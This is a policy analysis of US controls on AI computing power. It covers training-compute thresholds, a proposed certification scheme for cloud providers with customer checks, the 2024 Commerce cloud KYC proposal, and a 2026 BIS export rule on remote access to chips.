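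The BIS limit applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. A cloud company therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading one pool of 1,500 H100s over three of its own sites. It is less clear whether three competing companies, which may not know of each other's involvement, count as linked if a customer connects its accounts with them.

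Only the developer can count the whole run, so a law should make it report the total and name every provider it used. The government could check that report by setting a much lower threshold for providers to report large customers, then adding up their reports. With a threshold of 50 million TPP, or about 3,200 H100s, each third of the divided run would be more than three times the threshold. The developer would need at least 11 providers to stay below it. The lower threshold would also produce more reports about harmless work, and adding up the reports fails if the developer uses a different front company at each provider.

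### Computing after the main training

Developers can improve a model after its main training run through reinforcement learning, in which they have it attempt many problems and adjust it to make successful approaches more likely. If the main run took 7 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10²⁵, the model is over 10²⁶ only if the law counts both. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill refers to the total computing power used to train the system, which most naturally includes both. It is harder to say whether the total should include operations used to produce attempts that the developer then discarded.

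A second company could download a published model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and use another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. Together the two companies would have used more than 10²⁶ operations, but neither would have performed that many itself. A law would have to specify whether the first company's operations count toward the second company's total, and the original developer would have to publish its figure so that others could include it.

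The provider can only partly help measure the computing power used to train a model, by reporting each customer's running total over the past year. The developer would have to divide that total among its models and say how much went into training. A limit on capacity avoids the need for this breakdown. The Bureau of Industry and Security's control covers computing power for running advanced models as well as training them, but exempts systems that recommend products or content.

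### Do operations still indicate capability?

Legislators chose total training operations as the measure because developers can count them before anyone tests the model, and because models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Biometric Update notes that better algorithms can make a model more capable without a matching increase in operations, so some risky systems may fall below the threshold.

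The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the bill's 10²⁶ limit. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and coding tests. On the assumptions used above, 758 H100s could complete V3's main run in about four months. This example supports setting a low limit for foreign access, and it suggests that a 10²⁶ limit can miss a model close to the best of its day.

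Even within one company, the model trained with more operations is not always more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used fewer operations to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because it had concentrated on improving a smaller model after the main training. GPT-5 was still more capable. OpenAI then returned to a larger scale with GPT-6 Astra. The number of operations still seems a good way to find the few developers working at the frontier, but falling below the limit is weak evidence that a model is safe.

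Any fixed limit on computing operations will need updating, and there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a government that wants to supervise only the leading few has to raise the limit. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to produce the same dangerous ability, so a government concerned with that ability has to lower it. If the number of operations needed halved every year, for instance, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years. A legislature has to choose between these aims before it can say how the limit should be revised.

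Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That protects developers from sudden changes but could easily leave an outdated number in force for years. BIS can act much faster. It put the 12,000,000 limit into effect on the day it published the rule and is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the limit and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

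The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it lets the European Commission change that figure without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure if other evidence, such as test results or number of users, shows comparable capabilities or impact. A US law that gave a regulator similar power could have covered a model like R1 without lowering the threshold for all other models.

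## A separate certificate for compute providers

A separate certificate would set out what providers above a set threshold must prove before they can rent computing power to large AI customers. Two papers contain most of the elements of such a certificate, though neither sets out a complete scheme. Egan and Heim want every US provider above a threshold to check its large customers. Heim and colleagues add duties on security, record keeping and enforcement. In a single sentence, they also suggest a possible role for licensing providers, as governments license operators of critical infrastructure.

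| Part | What the two papers propose | What a full certificate would add |
|---|---|---|
| Application | No approval in advance: the duties apply to any provider above the threshold | The provider must pass an assessment before it serves a customer above the threshold |
| Security | Tougher standards for providers that can train the most advanced models | Assessors test each site against the standard |
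| Customer identification | Checks on the company, its owners and its stated purpose | Assessors sample the customer files |
| Usage records | Providers keep data on each large customer's chips and hours | A set format and retention period |
| Reports | Providers report high-risk customers and suspected violations, and perhaps all very large runs | A deadline, and a check of the reports against billing records |
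| Inspection | Government spot checks and investigations | Reassessment at fixed intervals |
| Suspension | The government can order a provider to stop serving a customer | The government can suspend the provider's own certificate |
| Appeal | A process for developers that lose access | A process for providers that lose their certificate |

### From application to appeal

Suppose a law requires a certificate to rent more than 50 million TPP, or about 3,200 H100s, to any one customer. A cloud company in Ohio has 20,000 H100s and wants to rent 10,000 of them to an AI developer. In its application, it lists its owners, sites, chips and resellers and includes its written procedures for security and customer checks. The authority needs a way to check whether the list is complete. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which would show whether the company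 had bought 20,000 or 30,000.

Independent assessors then visit. The security standard would probably start from an existing one, such as FedRAMP's, and add tests for sites that can train the most advanced models, because ordinary good practice is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service. It would also have to specify where the provider's responsibility ends. Providers normally secure the building, the hardware and the network, while customers manage their own log-ins, staff and data, so the Ohio company should not fail its assessment because a customer chose a bad password.

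For customer checks, Egan and Heim's draft list includes proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the name, date of birth, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would compare these details with official registries, ask what the computing power is for and watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose. It would report customers that match a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models needed. The last sign would also apply to honest developers, and OpenAI's request for its largest training run yet might well have matched it.

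The provider should finish these checks before the customer passes the threshold. Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations. They suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of it, and ending access at 100 percent if the checks are still incomplete. A customer using 32,500 H100s at the speed assumed earlier would reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so the warnings would come on days 45 and 72. The provider would usually know about such a customer much sooner, because customers order clusters of this size through a sales team.

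A customer's running total overstates the computation used to train its model, since developers also use rented chips for experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the number of operations in the final training run. A customer that used 10²⁶ operations in total might have trained its model with between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵.

Heim and colleagues would let providers keep most usage data private and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They leave compulsory reporting of very large runs as an option. A certificate would work better with compulsory reporting, because assessors can compare a list of reported runs with the billing records but would struggle to decide whether a provider should have suspected a violation.

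The Ohio company's certificate might last three years, with spot checks during that time. If the authority finds a problem with one customer, it can order the company to close that account, a step that Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible today. An order to block a particular model would not work at present unless the company looked at the customer's code or data. If the fault lies in the company's own procedures, the authority could bar it from taking new large customers, then suspend the certificate and finally withdraw it. The company should get written reasons, time to correct the fault and a hearing before someone who did not make the decision. In an emergency, the hearing could follow the suspension.

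Existing US law probably doesn't allow all of this. Egan and Heim thought a presidential order could start their scheme, at least for cloud companies. Heim and colleagues examined the available powers more closely. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers dealings with foreigners and works only while the president maintains a declared national emergency. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in his 2023 order to demand reports from domestic companies. That act lets the government collect information to assess industry, but it doesn't create a standing system of inspection. A certificate for providers with domestic customers would therefore need an act of Congress.

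### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The US Department of Commerce (2024) came closest to such a scheme in January 2024, when it proposed rules for American cloud companies that covered only their foreign customers. It based the rules on President Trump's 2021 order on foreign hackers' use of US cloud services and President Biden's order on AI. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

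The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required providers to identify every foreign customer, however small. Providers would have had to record the names of the owners, the means of payment, and the internet address and time of each log-in, and keep these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Each provider would also have sent the department a yearly "certification", which was its own statement about its customer checks, including how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify and when it would close them. The department could then have assessed providers it considered risky and requested audits.

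An exemption from the standard identity checks most resembled a certificate. To get it, a provider could have designed its own program for detecting abuse, with warning signs, staff training and oversight of resellers, and asked the Secretary of Commerce to approve it. The Secretary would have consulted the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and would have given credit for cooperating with police and sharing threat data with other providers. An approved provider would still have had to report large training runs and update the department every year. The Secretary could have revoked the exemption at any time, and the text provided no appeal.

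Providers would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model might be useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the chip model and the precautions against theft of the weights. In one of the text's examples, a US cloud company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits must report the developer's run. In another, a cloud company keeps its chips in another firm's building, and the cloud company must report rather than the landlord.

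The strongest power was called "special measures". If the Secretary found reasonable grounds to believe that a foreign person had a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, the Secretary could have ordered providers to refuse that person an account or attach conditions to it. A similar order could have covered a whole country. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, pointed out that a country-wide ban would shut out many legitimate users.

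Providers would not have had to comply with these orders until 180 days after the Secretary's decision, which would have lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Without an extension, an order would have bound providers for about half a year. A customer that began a 90-day training run on the day of the decision could have finished three months before providers had to comply. The power also depended on a record of malicious cyber activity, so it could not have stopped a customer without such a record from training a dangerous model.

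The public had until April 29, 2024 to comment on the proposed rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Gilbert + Tobin expected the rules to take effect later that year with few changes. They did not take effect, and AGORA lists them as proposed. When Trump rescinded Biden's order, he removed the main basis for the training reports. The customer checks are easier to revive because they rest on Trump's own 2021 order.

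### The Senate bill

In December 2024, five senators from both parties proposed a new specialist regulator. US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A single section of the bill covered the oversight of advanced models, chips and cloud services. AGORA's summary, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), suggests that the main duties would have fallen on developers. They would have had to follow standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the bill would have banned deploying models that posed too great a risk. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024) describes the office as a way to assist developers.

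The bill was introduced too late in the Congress to have any chance of passing, so its failure is little evidence of whether senators would support such an office. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists its introduction on December 19 and no later action, and the bill lapsed when the new Congress met two weeks later. Like California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed that September, it covered the supply of computing power within a law about AI models, whereas a stand-alone certificate would regulate that supply separately.

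### What providers can observe

A certificate is worth having only if providers can observe something that matters. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as highly feasible and measuring a customer's computing use as feasible. They think identity checks would probably work if providers were rigorous. A certificate could therefore give the government good reason to expect to learn who carried out a very large run, when, and how large it was, though not what the model could do.

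Even these facts are sensitive. Tim Fist, a co-author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, asks in Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024) whether a French AI laboratory would want an American cloud company tracking the models it develops, when that company is often a direct competitor. Anthropic is in this position when it rents from Google. Google already knows from its billing how many chips Anthropic uses, and through customer checks it would also learn the purpose of the work and perhaps the dates of planned runs. A certificate could require Google to keep those files away from its own AI researchers, and an assessor could test whether it does. A law that required customer checks without inspection would offer less protection.

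Customers may also distrust the government that receives the reports. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They answer that oversight of the largest training runs concerns few companies, and that privacy law protects companies less strictly than individuals. That is a fair defense of a scheme with a high threshold, but not of the 2024 proposal, which would have collected the log-in times of even a student in Lisbon renting a single server.

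Fist also warns that a customer that can afford a frontier training run can afford shell companies and false documents to get past identity checks. Heim and colleagues propose that providers do what banks sometimes do and commission intelligence reports on risky customers and their owners. This would be far too expensive for ordinary cloud accounts but reasonable for very large ones. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $43 million, and a provider earning that much can pay for an investigator.

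### One standard or many decisions

If 30 providers each signed 20 large customers a year, a licensing office would make 600 decisions a year. A body that certified providers for three years at a time would carry out ten full assessments a year, plus spot checks. Providers would know the requirements before they built their systems, and customers would wait less.

However, the 600 decisions would pass to the providers, which earn money by approving customers. This works for easy cases, such as a well-known drug company that wants 5,000 chips for three months, but it works badly for hard ones, especially those that depend on intelligence the provider doesn't have. A certificate should therefore leave some decisions with the government, for instance by requiring providers to refer every customer that matches a high-risk profile.

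Some duties are also hard to write as a standard that assessors would apply consistently. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to drop a foreign reseller that showed a "lack of good-faith efforts" to prevent abuse, or whose continued business increased the risk of abuse. Gilbert + Tobin noted that it would be hard to put such judgments into contracts and procedures. An assessor could easily check whether a provider had reviewed each reseller, but would find it harder to check whether the provider had judged them correctly.

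Small cloud companies also object to the cost. According to FedRAMP figures that Federal Times published in 2016, monitoring costs about $1 million a year. A provider that rented out 759 H100s around the clock at $2 per chip-hour would take in about $13 million a year and spend 7.5 percent of its revenue on monitoring. For a provider with 32,500 H100s, the share would be less than 0.2 percent. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their scheme covers only firms that can support very large workloads, but they acknowledge that new requirements could keep smaller firms out of the market and strengthen the biggest cloud companies.

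A high threshold solves most of this problem. Under the 50 million TPP limit, a provider with 759 H100s would not need a certificate. A growing company with 3,000 H100s would still have to pay for an assessment before it could sign its first large customer. The government could let the company apply with a plan, then assess it in full once it had some revenue, much as FedRAMP's Class A lets providers begin with an outside audit they already have. Another useful concession, from the 2024 proposal, would have let a firm that only resold a cloud company's services adopt that company's program of customer checks by agreement.

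A certificate can also make people less careful. A bank that lends to a data center, a developer choosing where to store its weights and an official reviewing an export might all treat "certified" as a reason to ask fewer questions. The authority can reduce this risk by giving the certificate a plain, precise name and publishing exactly what the assessors tested and when. It should avoid the name "AI safety certificate", which providers would want for their advertising.

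### Who assesses the provider, and who pays

Egan and Heim would give the job to a new unit in the Commerce Department, drawing on BIS, NIST and the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN. A permanent staff could learn how large clusters work, see many providers and notice when one company's records looked odd. The unit need not be large, because the regulated firms do most of the compliance work and pay for it. FinCEN had a 2024 budget of $229 million, while by one estimate US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime.

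Compute providers also know more than the regulator. Egan and Heim want companies to help design the scheme, and recommend including outside researchers and foreign regulators to prevent capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The danger seems greater for compute providers than for banks because there are so few providers. If five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, the people who understand their systems well enough to assess them will mostly have worked for one of the five. Microsoft has publicly called for customer checks on users of powerful AI, and it may be sincere while still preferring rules that suit a company of its size. Heim and colleagues see an advantage in having one department both promote the industry and manage its risks, but this also gives the department a reason to go easy on the largest firms.

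Private assessors could supply the missing expertise, but under FedRAMP the provider chooses and pays them. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. State rules required certain plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 such plants to a new system, in which the regulator's side chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

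Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), and many of their readings fell just below it. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent of plants exceeded the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants in the new system also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because some of the worst polluters cut their emissions.

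The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. It also took place in an industry with hundreds of plants and a well-defined quantity to measure, which another team could check by putting a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later. Some facts about a compute provider can also be rechecked, including the number of chips, the power they draw and the hours billed. But two honest assessors might disagree about whether a provider asked a suspicious customer the right questions. Assessors of large cloud companies may also worry more about their own reputations than the Gujarat auditors did, though they would have far more money at stake with each client.

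Even so, the result is a good reason not to copy FedRAMP's payment arrangement. Every certified provider could pay into a fund in proportion to the number of chips it rents out, and the authority could use the fund to hire assessors and assign them at random. With few qualified firms, the draw would sometimes pick one that already sold consulting to the provider, so the authority would need to exclude such firms. Officials could imitate the repeat measurements by applying for large accounts through invented companies and seeing which providers noticed.

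### What a provider stands to lose

The history of US banking suggests that customer checks need visible enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reporting rose sharply, and customers put more effort into evading the rules. The fine was modest for a large bank, so the prospect of further cases probably mattered more than the amount.

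The 2024 cloud proposal relied on IEEPA's penalties. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violators risked up to 20 years in prison. For the $43 million rental described above, the civil penalty could have reached $86 million. A provider could have petitioned against a penalty within 30 days, and the Secretary would then have had 30 days to decide.

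Losing a certificate could cost much more, since the provider would lose all its large AI customers, not just the proceeds of one deal. But providers would have the least reason to believe the threat where the loss would be greatest. If the authority suspended Oracle's certificate during a training run at Abilene, OpenAI would lose weeks of work because of Oracle's mistake, and the government might be depending on the resulting model. Officials would be reluctant to do this, and Oracle's managers would know it. A six-month ban on signing new large customers would be a more credible threat, because it would hurt Oracle without stopping anyone's current run. The authority would reserve full suspension for providers that lied or refused inspection.

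Like a fine, the threat does little when a provider followed the standard but was fooled by good forgeries, and carrying it out might only lead providers to conceal such cases. Egan and Heim suggest paying employees who report violations, as US banking law does. That would help uncover deliberate concealment, which spot checks can easily miss.

### Developers that supply themselves

Google's AI laboratory gets its computing power from Google, so a customer check would mean Google confirming its own identity. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and provider with the same owner have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and that close financial partners may too. They suggest more outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, direct inspection and possibly antitrust limits on such partnerships. They also look to banking, where regulators have long had to supervise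 banks owned by the companies that borrow from them.

Some parts of a certificate would still be useful. Assessors could test the security of Google's data centers and compare its reported training runs with power use and chip counts. Penalizing violations would be harder, because if a company needed the certificate only for renting out chips, it could lose it and still train its own models. To prevent that, Congress would have to require a certificate for operating any cluster above a certain size. Making compliance a condition of access to the latest chips, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would put pressure on a company that buys from Nvidia, but much less on Google, which designs its own.

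A Malaysian operator with no business in the United States would not need an American certificate, and Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in one country could drive both providers and customers to countries with looser rules. They consider a "club approach", in which only countries that adopt comparable oversight could buy advanced chips. This could hurt American chip sales and encourage other countries to develop their own chips. Enforcing the certificate abroad would also then depend on export controls.

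## Compute checks within export controls

Even a Malaysian cloud company that has never done business in the United States buys its AI chips from Nvidia or AMD, and US export law applies to those chips anywhere in the world. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has used this authority to regulate whom foreign data centers serve. A data center outside the United States now needs a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and the firms that sell it chips must ask about its customers.

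### How an export license attaches to a chip

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its use. BIS lists advanced AI chips under category 3A090 and servers containing them under 4A090. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the October 2023 rules, which required a license to send these items to countries including China, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Officials applied a presumption of denial to exports to China, meaning they would normally refuse a license, and a presumption of approval to exports to most recipients in countries without a US arms embargo.

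The same rules required a license to supply a recipient anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. For example, a seller needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Munich but not a German company in the same city.

Most AI chips sold to foreign buyers never pass through the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and other Asian firms build them into servers. BIS covers them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does.

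The license requirement can also apply again after the first sale, when an owner sends the chips to another country or when there is a "transfer (in-country)", BIS's term for a change of user or use within one foreign country. A hospital that bought 500 chips without a license would need one to pass them to a missile laboratory across town.

### Why BIS treated renting differently

BIS first advised in January 2009 that renting computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated hosted software similarly. A foreigner's use of a program on an American server did not count as an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the program.

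That was a reasonable position for ordinary business computing, where the customer could have bought similar machines at home. It became much harder to defend once the United States wanted to deny China the chips themselves, because a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips after BIS tightened its controls on China. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but a Chinese developer had less need for smuggled chips if it could rent them openly abroad.

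### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule uses the term "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that a presidential order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, told agencies to use the new term. The change has no technical meaning. The rule covers chips already on the market and doesn't depend on how intelligent a model is.

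Suppose a cloud company in Spain orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Paris start-up whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The start-up's share comes to about 15.8 million TPP, above the limit of 12 million, so the server maker needs a license even though neither Spain nor France is a restricted destination. BIS has no standing exceptions to this requirement and will consider applications case by case, with no presumption for or against them.

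The server maker needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of the planned use. Under BIS's rules, that includes awareness of a high probability of that use, so the server maker can't protect itself by not asking. Holland & Knight quotes a note in the rule that requires sellers to obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether persons in China or the other listed countries own or control any customer. BIS added the ownership question to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

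If the Spanish company refuses to provide this information, or never collected it, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before it ships. Ignorance is usually an advantage, but under this rule a cloud company with poor customer records may now find that nobody will sell it chips, even if it has no Chinese customers.

The two companies must also look beyond direct Chinese customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that another customer can count if it merely provides models to a Chinese company. For example, an Italian developer might rent 1,000 H100s, train a translation model and license it to hundreds of businesses, one of them a Chinese car maker. It is unclear whether the whole rental would then count toward the limit or only the car maker's tiny share. If the whole rental counted, the rule would cover a great deal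 of ordinary trade.

Once the chips are in Spain, the cloud company must get the license itself if it later takes on a Chinese customer above the limit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the server maker must warn the cloud company about this at the time of sale. Because BIS adds up access across linked data centers, Morrison Foerster suggests that firms with many sites consider separating the computing power they offer to Chinese customers from the rest, which would at least make it easier to count.

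Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the controls either. BIS normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small proportion of controlled American parts, but it has removed that exemption for sellers who know of a prohibited use anywhere along the supply chain.

### Ninety days for existing customers

A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by February 17, 2027 to continue. Under a presidential order from 1995, officials have up to 90 days to decide an export license application or refer it to the president, and they can pause that period while they wait for more information. A data center that applied three weeks after the rule took effect could therefore miss the deadline even if officials kept to their time limit.

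The consequence of missing the deadline is vague. The data center would "face future export restrictions", which suggests that it could lose access to new chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the existing prohibition that the license would lift, or explicitly say that a "significant" volume means more than 12 million TPP. An operator with a three-year contract has to decide by February whether to break the contract, without knowing exactly which law it would violate by keeping it. Sellers got a shorter concession. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

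### Five countries, American companies and recommender systems

A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers buyers there too likely to divert the chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that were already subject to such a requirement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

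Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips, the parties and the destination. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same servers. The exclusion doesn't apply to the control on renting, so Microsoft would need a license, like anyone else, to rent 1,000 of those H100s to a Chinese company. President Trump has also spoken of restricting American companies' overseas data centers, but it is unclear what he intends.

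The exemption for recommender systems applies only if customers use the computing power for nothing else, and systems that generate new content do not qualify. The provider's supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS allows the exemption because it believes online shops and social media feeds do not pose the same threat to national security.

This exemption will be hard to enforce. ByteDance, for example, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains chatbots, and it could use the same chips for both. A data center operator that can't see its customers' code probably can't tell whether a model will suggest videos or write software. The word "exclusively" in BIS's definition makes the exemption narrow, but the operator will mostly have to take the customer's word that a model qualifies.

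The table applies the rule to simple cases. In each, the customer rents H100s from one data center and no other restriction applies, such as an Entity List entry.

| Case | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company sends 5,000 chips to its own site in Malaysia for European customers | No | It has its headquarters in the United States, though its supplier must report monthly |
| The same site later rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | Yes | The rental exceeds 12 million TPP |
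| A Malaysian bank imports 100 chips for its own use | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An Irish data center rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations only | No | The recommender exemption applies, with a report to BIS |
| An Irish data center rents 30,000 chips to a Swiss developer with no Chinese links | No | The customer is not a covered company |
| A Texas data center rents 30,000 chips to a Chinese company | No | Nobody has exported the chips |

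### What export controls do well

BIS already had officials, license forms, investigators and penalties when it decided to act on rentals. A separate certificate would first need an act of Congress and then months or years of preparation.

The penalties are also heavy. A willful violation of US export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. A foreign operator may never appear in an American court, but BIS can still order others not to supply it. Cloud companies need new chips every few years, so such an order would come close to putting one out of business as long as Nvidia and its American competitors make most of the best chips.

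The Bureau of Industry and Security has extended this threat to governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, broader license requirements, a less favorable export control status or Entity List designations for the companies involved. Malaysia's government could ignore a request to inspect data centers more often, but it would be more reluctant to do so if that put the country's chip supply at risk.

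Controlling the supply of chips also makes it harder for a company that loses one source of computing power to switch to another. A Chinese company that could no longer rent computing power might try to design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. The November rule gives such factories fewer ways to treat a large chip as uncontrolled when they do not know its designer well. This is one advantage over certifying cloud companies, which would not affect chips made to order in Taiwan or South Korea.

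Finally, the rule makes chip sellers inspect their buyers. Nvidia has far more technical knowledge than most governments and can compare a data center's order with its power supply, customer list and past purchases. It will also have to review overseas cloud firms' customer checks before selling to them. Nvidia would rather make the sale, but under BIS's presumption an incomplete file is now a reason to delay it. Nvidia has the most influence over a buyer just before delivery. Afterward, its influence depends on the customer wanting to order again, and chips already sold may stay in use for five years or more.

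### Does BIS have authority over a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes controls on the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. It also covers certain activities of Americans, such as helping with nuclear weapons or foreign military intelligence. It doesn't mention providing access to computing power, such as when a Malaysian company lets a Chinese customer use its computers.

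BIS argues that renting a chip counts as using it. When a data center's customers change so that a permitted use becomes a prohibited one, BIS treats this as a transfer, even if the chip, its owner and its location stay the same. The analogy with chips going to a missile laboratory instead of a hospital is fairly good, since there too the government cares about how the chips are used and not who delivers them. It is limited, though, because a cloud customer never receives the chips as the laboratory does.

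BIS can surely refuse to let a server maker ship new chips to a data center that will serve Chinese companies, since the shipment is an export and limits on how an export is used are ordinary. Its position is weaker when the chips reached Malaysia lawfully two years ago and the operator now signs a new customer. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule. The bureau's own record supports that doubt, because BIS had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand the 2018 law to cover remote access to chips through the cloud. It would have had little reason to do so if it had been confident that it already had that power.

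The House of Representatives passed that bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. It lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate acts first. Enacting it would resolve most of this dispute, because data center operators could no longer argue that renting falls entirely outside export law. The rule would still need clearer wording.

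A second dispute is over whether the 50 percent test for a data center's main remote user applied before the new rule. In the new rule's introduction, BIS says its October 2023 rule always included the test, and it invites companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. A cloud company that built a site for a Chinese tenant in 2024 could point to BIS's published advice from 2009 and 2014. It could also ask why officials watched the business grow for three years if the 2023 rule already prohibited the arrangement.

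No court has settled either point. A lawsuit would be difficult, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A company might instead raise the issue when BIS tries to penalize it. Judges would then interpret the 2018 law themselves, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they need not defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Most operators will not want to be the test case, so BIS may get much of what it wants even if its legal position is weak.

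### Training at home and the customer's nationality

The November rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company that loses its rental in Malaysia could ask to rent the same number of chips in Virginia from an American cloud company.

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had partly covered this gap. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese company that trained such a model in Virginia would have needed a license to send the weights to China. BIS formally removed that control in November. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies identify the Chinese customer, but it never took effect. The US government may therefore learn more about a Chinese company that rents computing power in Johor than it would if the same company rented it in Virginia.

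The nationality test is also a crude guide to danger. A Chinese supermarket chain needs a license to rent 800 H100s for forecasting vegetable demand, because forecasting does not count as a recommender system, while a Swiss company can rent 30,000 without a license to develop a model that finds software flaws. A government worried about what a model can do would want to know about the Swiss company first. The test may still be acceptable for export control, which aims to keep computing power from a particular group of countries, because China's government can demand help from Chinese companies whatever they told the data center.

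Even a company's nationality can be hard to establish. The license requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but sellers must also ask about ownership and control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS is reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control without ownership. An AI company that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but keeps its Chinese founders and investors might fall outside the literal test and still raise a warning sign that its provider has to resolve. The provider may find it simpler to turn the company away, and BIS would never learn of that decision.

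### Can BIS handle the applications?

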